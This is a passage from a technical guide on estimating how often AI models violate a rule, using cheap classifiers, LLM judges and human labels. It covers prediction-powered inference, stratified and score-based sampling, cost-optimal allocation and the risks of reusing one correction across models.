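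*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the two-phase design to calculate how many expensive labels a study needs. If n* labels would be enough without a cheap grader, the study still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many outputs the cheap grader covers. With a target of 200 labels and a ρ² of 0.7, the minimum is 60. Cheap grades on 2,000 outputs reduce the requirement to 65, so grading more outputs could save at most 5 more labels. In the worked example, a study that would need 2,000 verdicts without a classifier needs at least 1,464 with one to reach the same precision.

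### When the judge's verdicts vary between runs

The estimate remains unbiased even if the judge sometimes changes its verdict, provided that the target is the average failure rate the judge would give if it graded the whole collection many times. Suppose the judge fails output i with probability p_i on each call. A single verdict on that output then equals p_i on average, so the estimate equals, on average, the mean of all the p_i, which is the target rate.

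The evaluator doesn't need to add anything to the standard error for this variation, because the spread of the sampled verdicts already includes it. Earlier sections split the 2% rate into 1,500 outputs that the judge always fails and 1,000 borderline ones that it fails half the time. The variance of a single verdict is then 0.02 × 0.98, the same as if the judge always failed the same 2,000 outputs, so the standard error from verdicts alone is 0.31 points in both cases.

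Random variation in the judge's verdicts limits how much a classifier can help, because no classifier can predict it. The borderline outputs contribute 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025, of the total variance of 0.0196, so even a classifier whose scores equaled p_i exactly for every output would have a ρ² of only 0.87.

The standard error does not cover changes that affect many verdicts together, such as an update to the judge model halfway through the run. It also does not cover the judge's systematic errors. If people would fail 1.1% of the outputs and the judge fails 2%, a larger judged sample will only bring the estimate closer to 2%. To estimate the human rate, the evaluator can have people label the random sample and use their labels in place of the verdicts, or apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's estimated rate.

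### Compared with correcting through sensitivity and specificity

An evaluator could also apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the classifier, using the judged sample to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. In the worked example, this would have a standard error of about 0.52 points, compared with 0.40 for subtracting the whole gap and 0.27 for the weighted estimate. One reason is that the correction uses the judged sample only to estimate the classifier's error rates. It doesn't use the number of sampled outputs that the judge failed, which is direct evidence about the failure rate.

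*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this ordering holds generally for pass/fail grades, given a large random sample of expensive labels. PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance any method can achieve without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which finds the rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the data, has the same variance. Unweighted prediction-powered inference has the next smallest, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has the largest. In simulations with 2,000 outputs, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than unweighted ones. When the cheap judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

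The paper also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and a random 10% of the human votes served as labels. The table gives the width in percentage points of the 90% interval for one model's win rate, averaged over 1,000 random choices of the labelled votes.

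| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The better methods also gained little from the judges, since the usual formula would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. Both judges were weak at this task. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is random guessing and 2 is perfect. Using the judges' verdicts without correction was much worse. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the resulting intervals never contained the true win rate.

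*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accepts some bias in return for less variance. The method is a form of maximum likelihood estimation that keeps the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate within ranges estimated from the human labels. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that models the judge separately at different levels of confidence had up to about 30% less error than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels, where the intervals of unbiased methods are widest. Evaluators who use this method should say so, because the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when the classifier is bad.

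Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference cannot directly use labels from a collection with a different violation rate, because the average gap depends on how common violations are.

### Intervals from small samples

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate assumes a fairly large sample, and for a rare violation it can extend below zero. *Efficient Inference* avoids this by calculating intervals on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), and converting the endpoints back to rates. For the sample above, this gives 1.6% to 2.7% instead of 1.5% to 2.6%. The difference would be larger with fewer judged outputs.

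Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and built the best ones into a Python package called evalstats. For a single pass/fail rate, the package uses the Wilson interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws a sample from the observed data and measures how much the estimate varies, but a small sample often misses rare cases, and redrawing can't add them. In one test comparing eight prompts on random sets of 20 items, the standard bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time.

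The package needs at least 15 expensive labels before it will report a corrected result, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. With so few labels the best weight is hard to estimate, so evalstats moves it towards a more stable value and widens the interval to reflect the remaining uncertainty. To plan a study, Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of labels that would be equally precise without a cheap grader:

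effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of expensive labels and N is the total number of items. In the worked example, 2,000 verdicts with the classifier are worth about 2,700 without it. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the cheap grader if ρ² is below about 0.2. In simulations, a ρ² of at least 0.4 made labels worth about 1.57 times as much on average.

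The worked example's ρ² of 0.27 is in between, so the decision depends on cost. The classifier is worth using because it costs $20 and saves about $35 by avoiding about 700 judge calls.

The minimum of 30 labels is far too low for a rare violation, because the number of violations in the sample matters more than the number of labels. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 55% chance of containing no violations. The verdicts would then all be zero, and so would the estimated weight, the estimated rate and its standard error.

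Complete agreement in a small sample causes a similar problem. If the classifier and the judge agree on all 30 sampled outputs, the measured gap and its estimated variance are both zero, but the classifier may still make errors on outputs outside the sample. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the sample, one a false flag and the other a missed violation, and disclosing this in the report.

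Arawjo also shows why the correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. The simulations compared groups with no true difference and counted how often a test on uncorrected judge scores detected one anyway. For ratings on a five-point scale, these false findings were most common when agreement between the judge and people was about 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers consider nearly perfect. A likely reason is that less random noise makes a small systematic bias easier to mistake for a real difference. A pass/fail judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time. Tests corrected with prediction-powered inference kept the rate close to the intended 5%.

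One demonstration used simulated scores to compare two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. Both versions gave feedback on the same 60 practice sessions, but one was instructed to write more plainly. The plainer version's true quality was 1.5 points higher on a 25-point scale, but the judge favoured long texts and scored it 0.08 points lower because its feedback was shorter. The correction used 15 human labels for each version and did not require knowing that length had caused the error. It put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

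### A test on agents' safety records

The *Case Study* in the documentation for GLIDE, another Python package for this kind of estimate, tests the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents at work that human experts have labelled as safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every record without examples. The experts had marked 52.5% as unsafe and the judge marked 65.5%, so the judge's rate was 13 percentage points too high. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.59.

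The test estimated the unsafe rate 1,000 times, each time with a different set of 100 expert labels visible and the rest hidden. A 90% interval should contain the rate computed from all the expert labels about 90% of the time. Intervals from the 100 labels alone and from PPI++ both did. Intervals from the judge's verdicts alone were narrow but centred on the wrong rate, so they contained the experts' rate far less often.

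With a correlation of 0.59, Arawjo's formula implies that 100 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 140 without it. The best version in the case study divided the records by type of application and spread the labels unevenly among the groups. Its 100 labels matched the precision of about 157 on average, which would narrow the 90% interval from about ±8.2 points to ±6.6. The judge made the estimate more precise but could not replace the experts, even though it had graded every record.

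### When the saving is at most half

The best weight reduces the variance by a factor of 1 − ρ², so a cheap grader can make each expensive label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit if both graders return pass/fail grades, the labelled outputs are a simple random sample, and the method treats the graders as black boxes. They then show when the limit is at most 2, which means that the cheap grader can save no more than half the expensive labels:

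0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ score of the evaluated model

Agreement is the share of outputs on which the cheap and expensive graders give the same grade. The model's score is the share of its outputs that the expensive grader passes. Under this condition, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5.

The paper is mainly about new models that may be better than any available judge. Suppose a new model answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and a cheap judge grades it by answering the same questions itself, with 85% accuracy. The judge's grades then match the true grades 85% of the time. Because this is lower than the model's score, the saving is at most half.

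The same condition is easily met when violations are rare. For a violation rate below 50%, it means that the classifier makes at least as many errors as there are violations. In the worked example, the model's score is 98% and the classifier agrees with the judge on 96.7% of outputs. The table shows how the classifier's benefit would change if it made fewer errors and the judge still failed 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs.

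| Violations caught | False flags | Total errors | ρ² | Value of one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2,940 | 3,340 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 200 | 0.90 | 10.1 |

If a classifier catches every violation but half its flags are wrong, it only halves the number of judge calls needed for the same precision. To save 90% of the calls, it would have to make about one error for every ten violations, which would make it almost as good as the judge.

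High agreement with the judge does not guarantee that a classifier will reduce the amount of judging needed. A classifier that flagged a random 2% of outputs would agree with the judge 96% of the time, but its correlation with the verdicts would be zero.

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbots' answers. The limit was below 2 in almost every case, often well below, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it graded. The exceptions were strong judges grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. But the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so better judges do not remove the limit if the evaluated models improve as well.

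A larger saving is possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. For example, it can be hard to write a working program but easy to see that a program does not run. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail grades also helped on MMLU. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the limit rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

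Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each separately can also avoid the theorem's limit, because the theorem's condition may not hold within some groups. But in the paper's tests on leading models, adding a judge to this kind of sampling rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels.

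## Deciding how many outputs to judge and which ones

So far the judge has graded a simple random sample of 2,000 outputs. An evaluator can often get a more precise estimate for the same money by changing the ratio of judged outputs to classifier-scored outputs, and by sending the judge more of the outputs whose verdicts are hard to predict.

### The best share to judge

Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often the model breaks the rule in general and can generate new outputs for free. The classifier scores every output, and the judge grades a random share s of them. If s is too large, the classifier does little to improve the estimate, and if s is too small, the evaluator pays for classifier scores but has too few judged outputs to correct them precisely.

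Let g be the price of a classifier call, h the price of a judge call, V the variance of a single verdict and T the number of outputs. With the best weight, the classifier predicts a part ρ² of the variance in the verdicts, and that part averages out over all T outputs. The rest averages out only over the sT judged ones:

variance = (V/T) × (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/s)

Each output costs g + sh on average, so a budget B pays for B/(g + sh) outputs:

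variance = (V/B) × (g + sh) × (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/s)

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on s. One, ρ²hs, rises with s, and the other, (1 − ρ²)g/s, falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best share:

s = √( (1 − ρ²)/ρ² × g/h )

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.27 and the classifier costs 0.4% as much as the judge, so it is best to judge about 10% of the outputs that the classifier scores. A budget of $100 pays for scoring 18,400 outputs and judging 1,930 of them. Compared with spending the whole $100 on 2,000 verdicts, this lowers the variance of the estimate by 21% and the standard error from 0.31 to 0.28 percentage points.

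Judging anywhere from 5% to 20% of the scored outputs gives a variance about 20% lower than spending the same money on verdicts alone, so the exact share within that range matters little. Scoring all 100,000 outputs and judging only 2,000 of them, or 2%, is less efficient. It costs $120 and lowers the variance by only 12%.

A better classifier lowers the best share and increases the gain:

| ρ² | Best share to judge | Reduction in variance |
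|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 8% | 34% |
| 0.63 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 86% |

The gain shrinks quickly if generating outputs costs money, because the evaluator has to add that cost to g. At half a cent per output, the best share in the worked example rises to 53%, and the variance is only 5% lower than with the judge alone.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived this kind of rule for an estimate that subtracts the classifier's whole gap. Their rule uses the average squared difference between the two graders in place of (1 − ρ²)V. In the worked example, subtracting the whole gap is less precise than using the judge alone, so under their rule the evaluator would judge everything and drop the classifier.

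They tested their methods on the win rate of GPT-4 against Claude 2.1, with a small fine-tuned Gemma model as the cheap grader and the majority of ten Gemini verdicts as the expensive one. Using settings from comparisons between other models, a version that sampled uncertain comparisons more often needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. The gains were smaller when the team had to estimate the settings from 200 fully graded examples.

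GLIDE's *Cost estimates available* simulates a case in which a human label costs $10 and a judge call $0.05. After a pilot of 150 conversations, the software recommends human labels for 9.3% of the rest. A budget of $6,000 then pays for 4,819 judge verdicts and 575 human labels, only 25 fewer than it would buy without the judge. GLIDE reports that the combination is worth 1,374 human labels, but this comes from a single simulated run. At the simulation's correlation of 0.65 between judge and human labels, 575 human labels combined with verdicts should be worth at most about 1,000.

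### Judging more of the flagged outputs

A simple random sample of 2,000 contains about 91 flagged outputs and 1,909 unflagged ones. The judge passes nearly all the unflagged outputs, so most of the 2,000 verdicts are predictable. Verdicts on the flagged outputs are much harder to predict because the judge fails about a third of them.

Neyman allocation gives each group a number of judge calls proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. If the judge fails a share p of the group's outputs, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

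| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 4,540 | 95,460 |
| Share the judge would fail | 35.2% | 0.42% |
| Standard deviation | 0.478 | 0.065 |
| Size × standard deviation | 2,169 | 6,166 |
| Judge calls out of 2,000 | 520 | 1,480 |

The unflagged group still gets most of the calls because it is so large, but the judge now sees one in 9 flagged outputs and only one in 65 unflagged ones. The evaluator has to undo this imbalance by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the collection, as in the previous section. If the judge fails 183 of the 520 flagged outputs and 6 of the 1,480 others, the estimate is

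4.54% × 183/520 + 95.46% × 6/1,480 = 1.98%

Dividing all 189 fails by 2,000 would give 9.5%, almost five times too high.

For groups with shares W of the collection, standard deviations S and n judge calls each, the standard error is √(Σ W²S²/n). Here it is 0.19 points, compared with 0.31 for a plain sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 5,600 verdicts to do as well. The allocation doesn't have to be exact:

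| Flagged outputs judged | Unflagged outputs judged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 91 (same share as in the collection) | 1,909 | 0.27 points |
| 300 | 1,700 | 0.20 points |
| 520 | 1,480 | 0.19 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.21 points |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.62 points |

Judging almost only flagged outputs is the worst choice in the table, twice as bad as ignoring the classifier. Even with the best allocation, about three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, where the judge finds only about six violations.

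In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined this design with prediction-powered inference. They split the outputs into ten equal groups by the cheap grader's score and gave the grader a separate weight in each group. Their allocation uses the standard deviation, within each group, of the human rating minus the weighted score. With only two groups defined by a flag, every output in a group has the same score, so subtracting it doesn't change the standard deviation and the formula reduces to the one above. On 2,727 summaries, 300 human ratings with this method gave an estimate about as precise as 600 without a cheap grader.

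### Where the standard deviations come from

The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations in advance but can estimate them from a pilot sample. When violations are rare, a small pilot can give poor estimates. For example, a random pilot of 200 outputs would contain about 191 unflagged ones, and there is a 45% chance that none of them would be violations. The estimated standard deviation for the unflagged group would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further judge calls to that group, even though it contains a fifth of all violations.

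It is safer to assume a failure rate somewhat above what the pilot suggests. If the evaluator guessed 1% for the unflagged group instead of the true 0.42%, the formula would allocate 372 calls to flagged outputs and 1,628 to unflagged ones, and the standard error would still be 0.19 points. The evaluator can also take the assumed rates from an earlier evaluation of a similar model.

Fisch and colleagues instead estimated the standard deviations from the cheap grader's own probabilities, which requires no pilot. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on data with complete human labels, so they could simulate any sampling plan and compare its estimate with the result from all the labels. Part of their data came from 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Their main test of how to divide the labels among score groups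 used ten groups and 250 human labels for each system.

Allocating labels by the grader's probabilities gave a lower mean squared error than allocating them by group size for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the grader gave every answer in its top group a probability near 1 of being supported, so that group received 5 labels instead of 25, but people rejected 23% of the group's answers. In the best case, the five lowest groups contained no variation, and the labels saved there were more useful elsewhere. Across 27 tests, some of them on preference data, making the probabilities less extreme before calculating the allocation helped in 20, and making them more extreme hurt in 26.

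Using a pilot's results to decide how many more outputs the judge grades in each group can bias the final estimate, because those results then also affect how much the pilot verdicts count in the average. Liu and colleagues measured biases of up to 1.83 percentage points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. An unbiased alternative counts the pilot outputs as known and uses the later sample only to estimate the rest of each group, but its mean squared error was about 19% higher with allocation by group size.

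They recommend starting with score groups and sampling each in proportion to its size. This works well for common outcomes, where grouping alone gave most of the benefit, and it needs no pilot. In the worked example, however, proportional sampling would lose much of the available gain. Verdicts in the flagged group have seven times the standard deviation of those in the unflagged group, so even a rough unequal allocation helps. Evaluators can avoid the bias from pilot results by fixing the allocation in advance, for example at 500 and 1,500 outputs.

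### Sampling by score

The evaluator can also give every output its own probability of being judged, based on its score. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate a rate this way. With a weight w for the classifier, as before, their formula becomes

estimate = w × (mean score over all outputs) + (1/N) × Σ (verdict − w × score)/π

The sum runs over the judged outputs, π is each output's probability of being judged, and N is the size of the collection. An output with a probability of 1 in 50 appears in one sample out of 50 on average and counts as 50 outputs when it does, so across many samples it counts as one output on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any scores, provided that every probability is above zero and the evaluator has recorded it. Judging only the 2,000 most uncertain outputs would break this condition, because the others would have no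 chance of selection.

The best probability of judging an output is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between verdict and score. If the score p is an accurate probability that the judge will fail the output, this square root is √(p(1 − p)). Taking the square root matters when violations are rare. Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty by the distance from p to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and sample in proportion to it. Under their rule, an output with a score of 0.5 is 500 times as likely to be judged as one with a score of 0.001, compared with about 16 times as likely with the square root.

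The table applies these rules to the four score bands from the section on cheap classifiers, using each band's true failure rate as p. The "half and half" column averages the probabilities from the uncertainty rule with an equal probability for every output.

| Score | Outputs | Judge would fail | Calls, square-root rule | Calls, uncertainty rule | Calls, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
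| 0.8 or more | 1,000 | 800 | 122 | 286 | 153 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3,540 | 800 | 453 | 1,143 | 607 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10,460 | 300 | 534 | 428 | 319 |
| Below 0.2 | 85,000 | 100 | 891 | 143 | 921 |
| Standard error | | | 0.15 points | 0.26 points | 0.15 points |

Sampling each band in proportion to its size would give 0.24 points, so the plain uncertainty rule is worse than ignoring the scores when choosing outputs. The rule assigns only 143 calls to a band of 85,000 outputs. Averaging its probabilities with equal probabilities removes almost all of the loss.

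### Minimum sampling probabilities

An estimate becomes erratic when some outputs have a very low probability of being judged. Suppose the classifier is confident about 50,000 of 100,000 outputs, and the evaluator has the judge grade 1 in 1,000 of those 50,000. If 50 of them are violations, the judge will usually find none, and the estimate will be 0.05 percentage points too low. About one time in 20, the judge will find one. That violation counts as 1,000 and adds a percentage point to the estimated rate, when the true rate for the whole collection is 2%.

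The estimate is still right on average, but these 50 violations alone add 0.22 points to the standard error, more than the entire standard error of the flagged and unflagged design. Raising the minimum probability to 1 in 100 would cut this to 0.07 points and require 450 more calls, which would cost $22.50. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) describes the general problem: the variance grows very large when the classifier makes a large error on an output that had a low probability of being judged. In the paper's post-election survey example, a poorly trained model made uncertainty sampling less precise than plain random sampling.

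Mixing in equal probabilities is a simple way to set a minimum:

π = (1 − λ) × (probability from the score) + λ × n/N

With 2,000 calls for 100,000 outputs and λ = 0.5, every output has at least a 1% chance of being judged, so no verdict counts for more than 100 outputs. Li and colleagues choose λ from estimates of the classifier's errors and allow for mistakes in those estimates. If the estimates are accurate and the sample is large, the result is at least as precise as with either kind of sampling alone.

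How much to mix in depends on the data. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), uncertainty sampling typically worked best with a λ of 0.75. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026), ignoring the uncertainty scores altogether gave intervals about as narrow as those from an even mix, and often narrower, on three real datasets and a synthetic one. The main example was again the post-election survey. Uncertainty sampling has less to gain there than with rare violations if the expected error varies less from item to item.

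Sampling from score bands is usually more practical than making a separate random draw for each output, because it fixes the number of judge calls in advance. Liu and colleagues compared ten score bands, sampled in proportion to their size, with the method of Li and colleagues, which gives each output its own probability of being judged. The individual probabilities gave a lower error for only 4 of the 19 systems, and the number of labels exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs.

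### When the judge finds no violations

When the behaviour is very rare, the judge may find no violations in the sample from the unflagged group. The estimated rate and standard error for that group are then both zero, but the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound. If a share p of the group were violations, 1,000 random outputs from it would contain none with probability (1 − p)^1000. That probability falls to 5% at p = 0.30%, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. A common shortcut for approximating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of outputs judged.

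Among 95,460 unflagged outputs, a rate of up to 0.3% means up to 286 violations. Suppose the judge has also graded all 4,540 flagged outputs, for $227, and found 20 violations. The evaluator can then report that the collection contains at least 20 violations and, with 95% confidence, no more than 306, or between 0.02% and 0.31% of its outputs. Reporting only the 0.02% would leave out any violations that may remain among the unflagged outputs.

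Lowering the classifier's threshold barely improves this bound. With a threshold of 0.2, the unflagged group shrinks to 85,000 outputs, and a clean sample of 1,000 still allows for about 255 violations. Judging more outputs helps more, because the bound is inversely proportional to the sample size. At the original threshold, a clean sample of 10,000 would lower the bound to about 29 violations and cost $500.

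The bound applies to the share of outputs that the judge would fail. If the judge catches only 90% of violations, the bound for actual violations rises to about 0.33%. For behaviour this rare, people should also check every output that the judge fails, because a few false alarms could outnumber the real cases.

### Adding human labels as a third layer

To estimate the human rate instead of the judge's, the evaluator can have people label part of the judged sample and correct the judge in the same way that the judge corrects the classifier:

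estimate = w × (mean score over all outputs)
+ mean over the judged sample of (v × verdict − w × score)
+ mean over the human-labelled sample of (label − v × verdict)

Here v is the weight for the judge. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this a cascade.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, as in the section on human labels. If the judge finds a rate of 2%, people would find 1.1%, and the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels is 0.45. The table shows the standard error of the human rate with 500 human labels. Sampling is plain random unless marked otherwise.

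| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 0.47 points |
| Random 500 of 2,000 judged outputs labelled | 0.38 points |
| All 100,000 outputs judged, random 500 labelled | 0.35 points |
| 2,000 outputs judged; people label all 40 fails and 460 of the passes | 0.27 points |

Judging the whole collection would cost $5,000 and reduce the error only from 0.38 to 0.35, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the human labels. Choosing better outputs for people to label would help much more, at no extra cost. Labels are most informative on the outputs the judge failed, because about half of those fails are false alarms. The evaluator must still weight the judge's passes and fails by the size of each group. The 460 labelled passes have only about a 40% chance of including a violation that the judge missed. If they include none, the evaluator should also report an upper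 bound on missed violations.

Kim's formula for the number of human reviews can help plan this layer. With a squared correlation of 0.7, for example, 100 human labels and 400 judge verdicts are enough to match 200 human labels alone. In the worked example, a standard error of 0.2 points would take about 2,800 human labels without a judge. With a judge, plain random sampling would still need at least 1,530 human labels, however many outputs the judge graded.

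Kim also considers having people label more of the cases in which the judge is unreliable. In one example, the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings is 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. The best design needs 94 human labels, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of its labels where the judge is already reliable. By the same formula, labelling both groups at the same rate would need about 101. Across the cases Kim tried, unequal rates saved at most 12.9% of the labels. The savings are much smaller than in the flagged and unflagged example because Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups, which is far from true for rare violations.

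When several judges are available at different prices, the evaluator also has to decide which to use. The method of Cowen-Breen and colleagues uses the judges' prices and correlations to calculate how often to call each judge or combination of judges, and how much weight to give each. It estimates the correlations from a set of outputs, 250 in the main experiments, that people and all the judges have graded.

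They tested it on human votes between chatbots, errors in mathematical solutions and the accuracy of biographies. It had a lower error than the simpler methods at every budget they tried. It relied mostly on the cheapest judge when the budget was small, and on combinations of judges when it was larger. On the chatbot votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was never the best choice, because its verdicts correlated with people's votes no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. On the mathematical solutions, letting the judge think longer improved its correlation with the correct labels but did not remove its systematic error.

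The intervals were less reliable when human labels were scarce. With 250 labels and a large budget for judge calls, the 95% intervals for the biographies contained the true value about 94% of the time. With only ten labels, coverage was well below 95% for every method tested, so automated verdicts could not make up for the lack of human labels.

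## Comparing models and repeating the measurement later

A correction learned from a judged sample holds only for outputs like those in the sample. An evaluator who compares two models, or measures the same model again months later, has to check whether the classifier and the judge each err in the same way on the new outputs as they did on the sample.

### Why one model's correction can fail on another

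Suppose models A and B each produce 100,000 outputs, and each breaks the rule in 2% of them. The classifier catches 80% of the violations in both sets. It wrongly flags 3% of A's clean outputs, as in the worked example, but 5% of B's, perhaps because B often repeats a dangerous request before refusing it. The classifier then flags 4.54% of A's outputs and 6.50% of B's, a difference of almost 2 percentage points, all from false flags.

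Correcting B's rate with what the evaluator learned from A does not solve the problem:

| Correction applied to B | Estimated rate for B |
|---|---|
| None | 6.50% |
| Subtract A's average gap (2.54 points) | 3.96% |
| Rogan-Gladen with A's sensitivity and specificity | 4.55% |
| Use A's failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs | 2.68% |
| Judge a random sample of B's outputs | 2.00% on average |

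The Rogan-Gladen correction makes the false difference larger, because it divides by A's Youden's J of 0.77. Only a judged sample from each model removes it. With 2,000 random verdicts per model, for $200 in total, the difference between the two corrected rates has a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. Judging more of the flagged outputs, as in the previous section, lowers the standard error to 0.27 points.

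A correction shared between models can reverse their ranking. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A shared Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and neither 95% interval included zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with human labels from each model put Gemma ahead again but overstated its lead, at about 14 or 15 points.

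Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J on the two models before sharing a correction. A clear difference rules out sharing, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction produced estimated gaps of 6 to 9 points between models that were 0.3 points apart.

As a compromise, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes reusing a correction but collecting some expensive labels for each new system to test whether the correction's average error is still zero. This test needs a large sample when violations are rare. Applying A's failure rates to B gives an error of 0.68 points, which is smaller than the 0.9-point standard error of a random audit of 200 of B's outputs. Judging 200 flagged outputs instead would cost $10 and probably reveal the problem, because the judge would fail about 49 of them,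 compared with the 70 expected from A's rates. That audit would still miss a change in the violations that the classifier doesn't flag.

### Pinterest's shared calibration

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that reuses one correction when estimating what share of the content people see belongs to categories such as AI-generated images. The system has run since January 2026 and covers about 100 experiments a day, each of which shows different versions of the service to different groups of users.

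The expensive labeller is a language model with prompts that experts have checked. It labels a recurring sample from the whole platform, and the system uses those labels to estimate the share r of views that belong to the category in each band of a cheap classifier's score. For an experimental group in which a share c of views falls in each band, the estimate is

estimated rate = Σ c × r

The system computes c from the group's own logs every day but takes r from the whole platform. "Calibrated once" here means that all experiments share one calibration, which Pinterest updates continuously. The company already needed the labelled sample for another purpose, so this method needs no extra labelling. Labelling every group separately every day would take around a billion labels a year for each category.

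The method assumes that, within a score band, the share of views in the category is the same in every group. Models A and B break this assumption, since the judge would fail 35% of A's flagged outputs and 25% of B's. Xu and colleagues found that the assumption held well across countries but less well across subjects. For example, images with the same score can be AI-generated more often in art than in home decor. Two language models may differ as much as two subjects do, because they share no outputs, whereas Pinterest's experimental groups see much of the same content.

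Pinterest audits the assumption by having the language model label fresh samples, daily for the whole platform and periodically for single experiments. In about 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time, and the two intervals overlapped 96% of the time. Independent intervals of similar width around the same true value would overlap about 99% of the time, so the system may have a small bias in some groups.

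Xu and colleagues describe three experiments in detail:

| Change tested | Change in rate, language model's labels | Change in rate, cheap score |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for one category | −0.70 points | −1.03 points |
| Filter for another category | −0.31 points | −0.49 points |
| New menu icon, first category | −0.13 points, not significant | +0.01 points, not significant |
| Change affecting a small subcategory | −0.16 points, not significant | −0.16 points, significant |

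The first two rows come from the same experiment. The cheap score gave the right direction for both effects but overstated their size by about half. In the last row, it gave consistently negative estimates of the daily difference, indicating an effect that the labels alone could not confirm. That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the days used the same values of r. Models A and B would also show a difference every day under A's correction, even though their violation rates are equal.

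### Comparing models on the same prompts

An evaluator can make a comparison more precise by giving both models the same prompts and having the judge grade both answers to each one. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce violations, and if each model gets a separate set, one may get more of those prompts by chance.

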